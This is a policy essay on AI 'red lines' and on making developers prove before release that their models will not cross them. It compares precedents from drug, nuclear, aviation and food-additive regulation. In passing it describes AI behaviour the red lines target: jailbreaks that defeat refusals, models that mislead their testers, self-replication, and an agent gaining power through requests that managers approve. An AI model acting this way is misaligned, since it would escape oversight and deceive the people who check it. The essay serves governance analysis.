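# Red lines for AI models: prohibiting outcomes and making developers prove compliance

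## What does it mean to prohibit an outcome and make developers prove compliance?

A red line for artificial intelligence is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that the ban's proponents consider too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Since 2023, some computer scientists and campaign groups have asked governments to write red lines into law, and to keep an AI model off the market until its developer has shown that the model will not cross them. These proposals mainly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models on large amounts of text, but even the companies understand their inner workings poorly.

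Suppose a country outlaws any model that enables a person to make a biological weapon, and a company wants to release a new model there. The company's testers asked the model several thousand questions about dangerous biology, and it refused to answer almost all of them. The biologists who read its answers disagree about whether a handful of them would help anyone make a weapon. Nobody has made a weapon with the model, but nobody outside the company has used it yet. May the company release it?

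Because the evidence is mixed, the prohibition alone does not determine whether the company can release the model. That depends on who has the burden of proof, the duty to produce convincing evidence, because that party loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the government has the burden, the release goes ahead, since no official can show that the model would enable anyone to cause harm, but if the company has it, the company cannot release the model. The standard of proof determines how much the company must show. A regulator who requires only that serious help be unlikely might accept the refusals as evidence, but a few thousand test questions cannot satisfy one who requires odds below one in a million.

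The proposal has two parts. One is an outcome-based prohibition, a rule that names the forbidden result and leaves the developer to choose how to prevent it (for example, by keeping material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, or vetting customers). The other places the burden of proof on the developer, a principle supporters call affirmative safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by researchers from Berkeley and Canada, defines it as a proactive case that a developer's activities keep risks below acceptable levels, which a regulator would set. Failing to find danger does not meet that test, because the model may be harmless or the search may have been inadequate. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, industry testing often checks for dangerous capabilities and does not verify safety.

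A rule can prohibit an outcome without making developers prove compliance, or require proof without naming an outcome. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) lists these bans among its examples of red lines. But a software firm does not have to prove in advance that its product will never score citizens; the authorities have to catch the violation. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, proposes the reverse. It would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety, but it doesn't specify an outcome the developer must rule out. The paper concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. This is difficult partly because "safe" covers so much. Naming an outcome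 gives the developer something narrower to prove, and requiring that proof gives the prohibition some force before anyone has been hurt.

### Where a rule can attach

A law can apply at four points between the start of a training run and a disaster: the inputs to training, the finished model's abilities, its behaviour, and harm in the world.

The main input that regulators count is compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and *Taking control* bases its prohibition on this count. Its great attraction is that an official can check it without knowing any biology, but it doesn't measure what a model can do with a pathogen.

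A rule about abilities applies to the model itself. *Safety Cases* (2024) quotes a California bill proposed that year, which would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". The company in the example would have to show that its model could not seriously help a weapon-maker, even when skilled evaluators tried to draw out its full abilities (known as elicitation).

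A rule about behaviour governs what the model does when people use it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' views and not the organisation's, offers the example of requiring developers to design systems that refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. The refusals must hold up against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The post's detailed version of the rule bars detailed, actionable assistance to an "unauthorised user", which could allow such assistance to authorised users.

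The last stage is harm. In 2023 an American radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely claimed that someone had accused him of embezzlement. Defamation law required nothing of OpenAI before it released the chatbot, and let him sue only after the alleged harm had occurred.

Whether a model complies can depend on whether the rule covers its abilities or its behaviour. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it fails a rule about abilities and passes one about behaviour. Whether it continues to pass depends on who controls it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that anyone could trivially remove the refusals from an open-source model (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). So when a developer gives a model away, a promise about its behaviour is worth little unless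 the model also lacks the ability to do what the promise rules out.

Read strictly, the law in the example concerns uplift rather than either of these. A model enables a person if it raises their chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools available without it. A model might answer an alarming question without enabling anybody, because the same answer is in any university library. It might also refuse every alarming question and still help someone through a long series of innocent-looking ones. The company's count of refusals measures the model's behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the model does what the law forbids.

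### Uses and behaviours

Supporters of red lines distinguish use red lines, which bind the people who deploy or use a system, from behavioural red lines, which bind the system itself, whatever its user asks for. Both appear in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), and the OECD post gives an example of each. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces allows capable surveillance software to exist but forbids people to use it there. Under a behavioural red line, an AI agent must not track the neighbours' movements even when its owner, worried about burglars, tells it to.

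A machine cannot be fined, so the legal duty under a behavioural red line falls on the developer. These red lines nearly always come with demands for proof in advance, because a developer can, at least in principle, produce evidence about a model that it built and can test as often as it likes, whereas no company can show how millions of strangers will behave. In the biological case, the two kinds of rule do not conflict, since one punishes the person who sets out to make a weapon and the other requires the developer to build a model that would be no use to that person.

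### Before release or after harm

Control before release means that a model stays off the market until its developer has met the requirement. Penalties after harm let the developer decide whether to release the model, but make it pay if the model causes harm. The distinction is not sharp, because a large enough penalty also influences developers before release if they expect to pay it. Russell has argued for both. At a London technology festival in September 2023, he proposed that a system that crosses a red line should be taken off the market at once and its developer fined 10% of its annual revenue (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). He said the fine would give companies a huge incentive to design systems that stay within the limits.

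The OECD post accepts that liability, fines and criminal penalties deal with some harms, but argues that they cannot deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control. The same reasoning applies to an engineered epidemic. A court can award a defamed radio host money that partly repairs the wrong, but the damage from an epidemic could exceed the worth of any company, and a firm that faces bankruptcy at a certain level of harm has no further financial reason to fear harm above it. The argument is strong for catastrophes and much weaker for ordinary injuries. Control in advance also holds back models that would have hurt nobody, and the one in the example may well be among them.

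### Where the idea came from

Calls to prohibit certain AI systems predate today's chatbots. The Universal Guidelines for AI, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy developed in 2018, opposed secret profiling and social scoring and included a "termination obligation" for systems no longer under human control. Russell took up that obligation in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023, and built a wider proposal around it.

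In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell argued that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He said regulators also cannot prescribe a design with reasonably guaranteed safety properties, as they do for standard nuclear plants, because existing methods for making language models safer are "highly porous". But a legislature can list behaviours that no acceptable system would show. Russell named self-replication and breaking into other computer systems. He said that systems that give guidance on biological or chemical weapons "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", and used the same words about systems that defame real people. A system that did any of these things would be withdrawn immediately, and its provider might be fined. He considered these requirements necessary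 but not sufficient for safety, and expected them to push developers to research how to make their systems predictable and controllable.

Four days before the hearing, the major AI companies had published voluntary commitments that listed several forms of unacceptable behaviour. Russell pointed out that the companies had promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

Russell's testimony also placed the burden of proof on providers, though as a general principle. He observed that providers of nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and even sandwiches must show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. "If that's not possible, so be it," he said. Near the end, he applied the idea to hardware. Today's computers run any program not known to be malicious. He wanted machines that run only programs known to be safe, each carrying a proof that the chip could check.

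By the December forum, Russell had explicitly joined the two parts. He wrote that "safe" was too general and ill-defined a requirement, but that government could at minimum require proofs that systems would not exhibit certain obviously unacceptable behaviours, which he called red lines. Some people at the September festival had disliked this direction. Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's secret intelligence service, warned that heavy regulation could leave the country dependent on China, and the startup founder Roeland Decorte told Taylor that regulators would never have the expertise to know what is inside an individual algorithm. Placing the burden of proof on developers partly answers Decorte's objection, because regulators then don't have to find the evidence themselves, though they still need expertise to judge it.

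In October 2023 Russell, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at Ditchley Park near Oxford. In a statement printed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants recommended red lines that, if crossed by an AI system, would mean immediately terminating it and all its copies. They also recommended that before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, developers demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross these lines.

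That first statement did not specify the red lines, but the second meeting, in Beijing on March 10–11, 2024, produced a list. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appear below, with the point at which each one applies.

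| Red line | What the signatories would rule out | Where it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Ability |
| Power seeking | Actions by a system that unduly increase its own power and influence | Behaviour |
| Assisting weapon development | A substantial increase in people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or a violation of the biological or chemical weapons convention | Uplift to users |
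| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Ability, defined by the harm |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability to cross the other four lines | Ability |

The list no longer includes defamation, and everything left on it is on the scale of a catastrophe or could lead to one. The drafting is inconsistent. The replication line prohibits a model from being able to copy itself, even if it never does, while the power-seeking line prohibits only attempts to seize power. The fifth line differs from the other four because it protects the evidence about them, which is worth very little if a model can fool the people who test it.

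The signatories also say the "onus should be on developers to convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, and suggest rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These methods differ greatly in strength, since an evaluation samples only some of the things a model might do, while a mathematical proof would cover every case within its assumptions. The sentence leaves open both the standard of proof and who must be convinced. The scientists were more definite at their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for a demonstration to domestic authorities, and for a high-confidence safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) from developers whose models exceed set levels of capability. Weaker models would need only limited testing.

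None of these statements is binding. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the host's release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The dialogues have continued, and campaigners launched a wider appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in September 2025. The latest meeting, in London in 2026, focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories of its declaration warned that people with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

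### Four answers to the same company

People who agree that no model should help anyone make a biological weapon still disagree about what to do with the company in the example.

Supporters of proof before release want developers to wait until their evidence of safety is good enough. They include Russell, the IDAIS signatories and, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua. Supporters of thresholds would let developers proceed unless a model's measured abilities or risks reach a stated level, when they must add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published briefs on how to set such levels. The two groups overlap, since *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes thresholds and also makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety. *Taking control* is more critical of company policies that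 rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, arguing that they reverse the burden of proof by letting development continue until the risks have already materialised.

A flat ban would make the company's evidence irrelevant, because the law would forbid that class of model or forbid training for a period, as the 2023 open letter seeking a six-month pause proposed. Those who prefer liability after harm would let the company release the model today on its own judgement, and hold it to account in court if somebody used the model to do what the law forbids.

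## Why should the developer carry the burden of proof?

In the biological example, the company cannot prove that its model is safe, and the government cannot prove that it is dangerous. Someone still has to decide whether to release it. The argument for putting the burden of proof on the company starts by comparing the consequences of releasing a dangerous model with those of withholding a safe one.

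### A rule for deciding

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if the model is safe and does harm H if it is dangerous, and that the probability of danger is p. The expected gain from release is

(1 − p) × B − p × H

Not releasing the model brings neither the benefit nor the harm, so release is worthwhile only when its expected value is above zero. This happens when p, the probability of harm, is below B/(B + H). If the harm would be 999 times as large as the benefit (B = 1, H = 999), p must be below 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

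Nobody in the example knows p, so nobody can settle the question by comparing it with 0.1%. Biologists who find the model's answers harmless might put p at 0.01%, while their worried colleagues might put it at 1%. The expected gain from release is +0.9 if the first group is right and −9 if the second group is. Neither the government nor the company can prove which group is right, so the release decision again depends on who has the burden of proof.

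A regulator could avoid the problem by settling on a single probability. Giving the two groups equal weight would yield about 0.5%, and the regulator would refuse the release. Release would be justified only if the regulator were at least 91% sure that the optimists were right, because wrongly releasing the model is ten times as bad as wrongly withholding it. When the possible harm is that much larger than the benefit, the regulator already has reason to demand evidence of safety. If harm and benefit were equal, the threshold would fall to 50%, and there would be little reason to hold a model back without evidence of danger. The argument is therefore much stronger for engineered epidemics than for defamation.

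### Who is best placed to produce the evidence

The developer has the model, the training data and the results of its internal tests, and outsiders see only what it lets them see. Carrying the burden of proof also gives the developer a reason to test its model, because it loses if it offers no evidence. If the government had the burden, a developer could avoid producing evidence against itself by not testing. But governments know far more about weapons than developers do and keep much of that knowledge secret, so a developer may be unable to tell whether an answer from its model would really help someone build one. In that case, it would need the government's help to meet its burden.

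Developers also profit from releases, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose the company in the example expects a fifth of the total benefit (0.2) and is worth 10 on the same scale. Society would lose 999 in a catastrophe, but bankruptcy limits the company's own loss to 10. By the same formula, the company expects to gain from release whenever p is below 0.2/(0.2 + 10), or about 2%. That is twenty times the limit for society, so even a careful company could release a model that everyone else would want withheld. According to Fortune (2023), Russell said that his proposed penalties would put "the existential risk on the company", but a fine cannot take more than the company has.

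The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For many AI harms that is probably the developer, who can filter its training data once or monitor all its customers with one system, while every hospital in the world would have to prepare separately for an epidemic. Companies that make DNA to order are an exception, because they can check what their customers are buying, which also catches people who never used a chatbot. Calabresi's argument supports placing a burden on the developer, but other companies may deserve one too.

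Finally, wrongly approving a model can be harder to undo than wrongly withholding it. A regulator can approve a withheld model the next year, but nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it, and courts can't compensate people who have died because of it.

### The argument from international law

International law has a similar argument about states that want to do something dangerous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the precautionary principle to AI. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. During the climate negotiations of the 1990s, a diplomat from Vanuatu said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states could not wait for conclusive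 proof.

Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle requires. On a weak reading, it only permits states to restrict a product before the science is settled. On a stronger one, it requires them to act. On the strongest, it reverses the burden of proof, so states should not let anyone sell a potentially harmful product until the seller proves it safe. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice defended this reversal in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it.

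There are some precedents. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste had to report studies showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) goes further and says activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.

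But Weeramantry was dissenting, and in 2010 the court took the opposite view. In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, it held that a precautionary approach might help interpret their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that the strongest reading lacks sufficient international support. Existing law therefore doesn't oblige governments to make AI developers prove safety.

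The weak reading may be more useful in practice. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that demanded proof from AI companies could cite that ruling if a trading partner objected, although asbestos has health effects that doctors can measure.

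### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

Companies in several dangerous industries already have to prove safety before they sell anything. In 1937 an American firm sold a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. No law had required the firm to test the mixture. Congress responded in 1938 by making manufacturers submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). However, a company could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days, so a drug could go on sale because officials were too busy to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show that a drug works as well as that it is safe.

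The FDA has traditionally looked for two successful trials before approving a drug. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual significance level, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Trials can show much less about rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a given side effect, the company can rule out only a rate above about 1 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence), so doctors go on reporting problems after approval. The FDA also accepts drugs with known dangers when the benefits are large enough. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that companies trying to build superintelligence should likewise have to prove that it benefits people, as well as that it is safe, but added that safety is much easier to define for an aircraft than for superintelligence.

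The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the burden of proof on the company that wants a licence. Since 1986, its goals have been that living near a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's existing risk of dying in an accident, or to their risk of dying from cancer. A footnote in *Affirmative safety* correctly explains that this figure is a fraction of other risks, but *Taking control* wrongly presents it as a chance of less than 0.1% that a reactor increases cancer risks. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year when the commission set the goal, so a neighbour's risk of being killed by a reactor accident should be no more than about 5 in 10 million a year.

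Designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. This limit applies to each reactor separately, so the total risk still grows with the number of reactors. If all of the world's roughly 400 reactors were exactly at the limit, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years.

The target for airliners is stricter. A manufacturer must show that any failure that would cause a catastrophe is likely to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the record of older airliners, which had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours. Faulty systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one every ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them.

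A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to demonstrate this failure rate through test flights. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail, then calculate how often the failures would coincide. If three independent units each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. Boeing rated a malfunction in the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. The US aviation regulator certified the aircraft, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had carried the burden of proof, but the regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

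### An absolute prohibition on carcinogens

Drug, nuclear and aviation regulators all tolerate some risk, but in 1958 the United States adopted a stricter rule for food additives. Congress required manufacturers to show that new additives were safe and, at the urging of Representative James Delaney, provided that no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The Delaney clause is probably the closest precedent for an AI red line that developers must prove they will not cross. It prohibits a specific outcome, applies before sale, and makes no exception for small risks or large benefits. Its supporters valued this simplicity because companies could not argue with officials about how much cancer risk was acceptable.

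In the 1950s chemists could typically detect contaminants at levels of parts per million, so in practice a ban on any carcinogen covered only the amounts they could detect. By the 1980s they could detect parts per billion or less, and animal tests had identified many more carcinogens. The clause had therefore become much stricter, although Congress had not changed its wording.

The first big confrontation came in 1977, when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after rats that ate huge doses developed bladder tumours. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and after a public outcry Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label. Scientists later found that the tumours resulted from a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

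The FDA then tried to exempt trivial risks. In 1986 it approved two cosmetic dyes under a parallel clause for colourings, after estimating the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court struck down both approvals the next year because the law contained no exception for trivial risks. After another court ruled similarly on pesticide residues in 1992, Congress replaced the clause with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm for those residues. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA cited it in withdrawing permission for Red No. 3, a food dye that causes tumours in male rats, even though the agency said the dye does not cause cancer in people in the same way.

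A law against any uplift would probably develop in the same way. As evaluators improved, they would find that nearly every capable model helps a weapon-maker slightly, if only by explaining a textbook. The law would then forbid more models each year without making anybody safer. The scientists who met in Beijing avoided part of this problem by prohibiting only a substantial increase in people's ability to design weapons.

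### Affirmative safety and company policies

*Affirmative safety* follows the nuclear approach more than the Delaney clause, because the developer would have to show that it meets a numerical limit for each kind of risk. Purely as illustrations, the paper suggests limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for serious misinformation and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. By the decision rule above, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the harm would be about 100,000 times the benefit. The paper does not specify whether its limits apply per year or per model. This matters a great deal, because a hundred models that each just met the biological limit would together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

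A developer would support its claim with evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about its own security and safety culture. A good record would not be enough. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, but Feynman considered the damage a warning because engineers did not fully understand it and so could not know that the next flight would survive. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's first year without causing harm is weak evidence if its developer cannot explain why it caused none.

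Several companies have adopted responsible scaling policies, under which they test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when they find them. *Taking control* argues that these policies reverse the burden of proof, because a company doesn't have to add safeguards for a dangerous ability that its testers miss. It argues that testers will miss some because nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or of the situations in which a model might use them. It also criticises the 2023 policies for allowing companies to break their own commitments if a competitor seemed to pose a greater danger.

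The charge is fair for models in which testers have found nothing alarming. Once they do find something, a scaling policy can place the burden on the company. In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic promised not to develop models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse until it could protect them from theft by non-state attackers. A company can also take precautions when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Whether a scaling policy reverses the burden of proof therefore depends on what the company does after an inconclusive test. But even a cautious company judges its own evidence, and no government can make it keep its promise.

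### Is the rule a ban in disguise?

If nobody can prove that a model is safe, a law that demands proof is a ban. Supporters of the rule provide much of the evidence for this objection. *Taking control* says that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, and Russell doubts that any large language model could demonstrate compliance with even a short list of red lines. The World Economic Forum also reports concerns about whether compliance is technically feasible.

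*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why proof is so hard. Crash tests work because physics connects them to other crashes. A car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, when the forces are smaller. Drug trials rely on biology in the same way to predict how similar patients will respond. No comparable theory connects a language model's answers in a test to its answers elsewhere.

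Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with requests in which every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help" and no innocent one does. The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and then explain bomb-making to a child who phrased the question differently. They conclude that a test of any size cannot show how such a model will behave in future. That is too strong for ordinary use, since a large random sample of real conversations would show roughly how often the toy fails in similar ones, even if nobody knew why. But people who want to build a weapon do not choose their questions at random, so the conclusion mostly holds for deliberate misuse. Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval when AI systems make high-risk decisions and clear warnings to users elsewhere, rather than a ban.

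Russell replied to the objection in September 2025, at the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", he said, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He pointed out that nuclear developers did not build plants until they had some idea how to stop them exploding. He accepts that the rule would halt some development but denies that this is a defect. Unlike a flat ban, the rule lets a company end the halt by finding convincing evidence, which gives it a reason to pay for the research. But the halt might last a very long time, because developers of language models have no equivalent of the calculations that nuclear engineers could use to predict how a reactor would behave.

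Waiting is also much easier to accept for AGI than for products already on sale. If the rule applied to today's chatbots, complying would mean withdrawing tools that hundreds of millions of people use.

Requiring developers to prove compliance could block models that would have caused no catastrophe. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse. Its far more capable successor, GPT-3, came out in 2020 and caused no catastrophe. One of the Global Call's lead organisers has conceded that banning models at GPT-3's level would probably have been a mistake, but maintains that caution was reasonable on the evidence of the time. A strict requirement of proof would have led to that mistake, because OpenAI could not have proved in 2020 that GPT-3 would never cross a red line.

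One such error does not refute the rule. Suppose a regulator withholds 100 models that each have a 1% chance of being dangerous. About 99 will be harmless, so on the earlier figures the regulator gives up benefits of 99 to avoid an expected harm of 999. But if the true chance were one in a million, the regulator would give up benefits of almost 100 to avoid an expected harm of 0.1. GPT-3 is a reason to suspect that early estimates of danger tend to be too high. The same organiser would probably confine red lines to severe international risks.

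### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths and lost wealth. In the 1980s AIDS activists accused the FDA of letting patients die while it waited for better evidence, and the agency created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases. Critics of AI regulation make a similar case. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the precautionary principle can be paralysing, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks and the principle would forbid both.

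The decision rule can include delay. Suppose that waiting a year loses 5% of the benefit, and that by the end of the year the company will know whether its model is safe. Waiting gives up 0.05 to avoid a possible loss of 999, so it is the better choice if the probability of danger is above about 1 in 20,000. The limit was 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example, where the only alternative was to give up the model for good. If the year's research produces nothing, however, the company faces the same choice again with 5% of the benefit gone. How long it is worth waiting therefore depends on how quickly researchers learn to produce the evidence.

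Sunstein makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability people cannot estimate. He accepts a large margin of safety against them, provided that regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve it. Russell goes further and denies that society has to choose between AI's benefits and its safety. At the Global Call's launch, he told reporters it was "nonsense" that medical diagnosis requires accepting "world-destroying AGI", The Verge reported. His argument is convincing for a program that only reads X-rays but less so for a general model, because some of the biology that helps a vaccine researcher would also help a weapon-maker. Russell also told the Senate that AGI would have enormous economic value if handled well, so even on his view, waiting would delay those benefits.

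### Who could afford the proof?

Requiring proof could also leave the market to the largest companies, which, unlike start-ups, can spread the cost of a thousand-page submission over hundreds of millions of customers. Proof is expensive in medicine, where Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated that the decisive trials for a new drug cost a median of $19 million. Established companies might even welcome an expensive rule that kept rivals out.

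Supporters would exempt most developers. *Affirmative safety* covers only advanced systems that could endanger whole societies, and *Taking control* would not regulate AI development below a set amount of computing power. But a limit that initially applies only to the largest companies may soon apply to much smaller ones. In 2023, *Taking control* proposed prohibiting private training runs above 10^24 operations, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT, and requiring proof starting somewhere below that level. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which used roughly three times the proposed limit, had cost less than $6 million in computing time.

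Governments could pay for some of the work. The FDA waives its application fee for a small company's first drug, and a public laboratory could similarly run the most expensive tests for small AI developers. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models. They could rely on the original developer's proof, as an airline relies on the manufacturer's certificate for its aircraft, unless they retrained the model in a way that might weaken its refusals.

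## How can a prohibited outcome be defined precisely enough to test?

A developer cannot prove that its model complies with a rule until someone has defined what counts as breaking it. In the biological example, the biologists who disagree about the company's test results may also disagree about what it means for a model to "enable" someone to make a weapon, and more test results will not resolve that second disagreement.

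### What makes a good red line

In March 2025, a World Economic Forum council that included Russell named three properties that a red line should ideally have. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation does severe harm and clearly goes against social norms. Universality means that the rule applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. The council also wanted compliance to require more than a simple filter on the model's output.

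The council listed nine candidates and admitted that some lack one or more of these properties. Defamation and discrimination are not universal, since countries define them differently. "Advising on weapons of mass destruction" is among the most unacceptable behaviours, but the council conceded that it is difficult to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A microbiologist might already know everything in a paragraph of laboratory advice and a beginner might not understand it, while a graduate student might find in it the one step they were missing. A tester who reads only that paragraph cannot tell how much it would help the user.

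The outcomes that are easiest to define precisely are often not the most serious. For example, a tester can check whether a chatbot claims to be human by asking it, but most such claims do little damage.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), workshops held by the Global Call for AI Red Lines converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and lethal autonomous weapons. A government could endorse all six and still have no way to decide whether a particular model breaks a rule about any of them.

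*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI red lines partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain risks outright instead of trying to manage them. Prohibitions were easier to define in arms control, where an inspector can recognize a landmine, for example. A model that could help someone make a weapon is usually the same model that helps students with their homework, so the drafters of an AI rule have to describe a prohibited kind of help rather than an object.

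### Narrowing the grey area

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's site, proposes that drafters first mark out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then work through specific cases in the grey area until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Policymakers, regulators and experts would do this work, and developers would have to prove compliance only once the line is clear enough. Otherwise, developers would have to satisfy every possible reading of a vague rule.

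The post considers self-replication one of the easier cases because it involves identifiable actions. An AI agent that copies its own files to the company's backup server on an engineer's instructions is doing routine maintenance. An agent that uses a stolen password to start a copy of itself on somebody else's server has clearly crossed the line. Other cases are less clear. An agent told to keep a website running might start fifty more copies of itself when traffic rises, or an agent might split a long task among helpers that run the same model. Drafters could settle both cases by requiring a named person to approve in advance how many copies the agent may start and where. A tester could then give the agent an opportunity to exceed that limit and check the server logs.

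The red line that the scientists agreed on in Beijing also covers systems that improve themselves, and self-improvement is harder to define precisely. An agent that writes slightly faster code for the computers that will train its successor has arguably improved itself. The same could be said, less convincingly, of any program that tidies up other programs.

Power-seeking is even harder to define. The Beijing statement prohibits actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence. The OECD post asks whether that would include giving a persuasive answer, or acquiring extra computing power for a harmless goal set by the user. The post's trial definition is any action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. This avoids the vague word "unduly", but it also covers an agent installing a powerful program at its owner's request.

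Adding "without permission" would excuse that agent. It would also excuse a system that gradually took over a company by making requests that the managers always approved, and AI systems may be more likely to gain power this way than by open defiance. The post's other suggestion is a list of special cases. A list could forbid an agent to open bank accounts or change its own access rights, and testers could check each item, but an agent could still gain power in ways that nobody had listed. For power-seeking, then, the method produces some clear prohibitions but leaves many cases unclear.

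### Five choices in the biological rule

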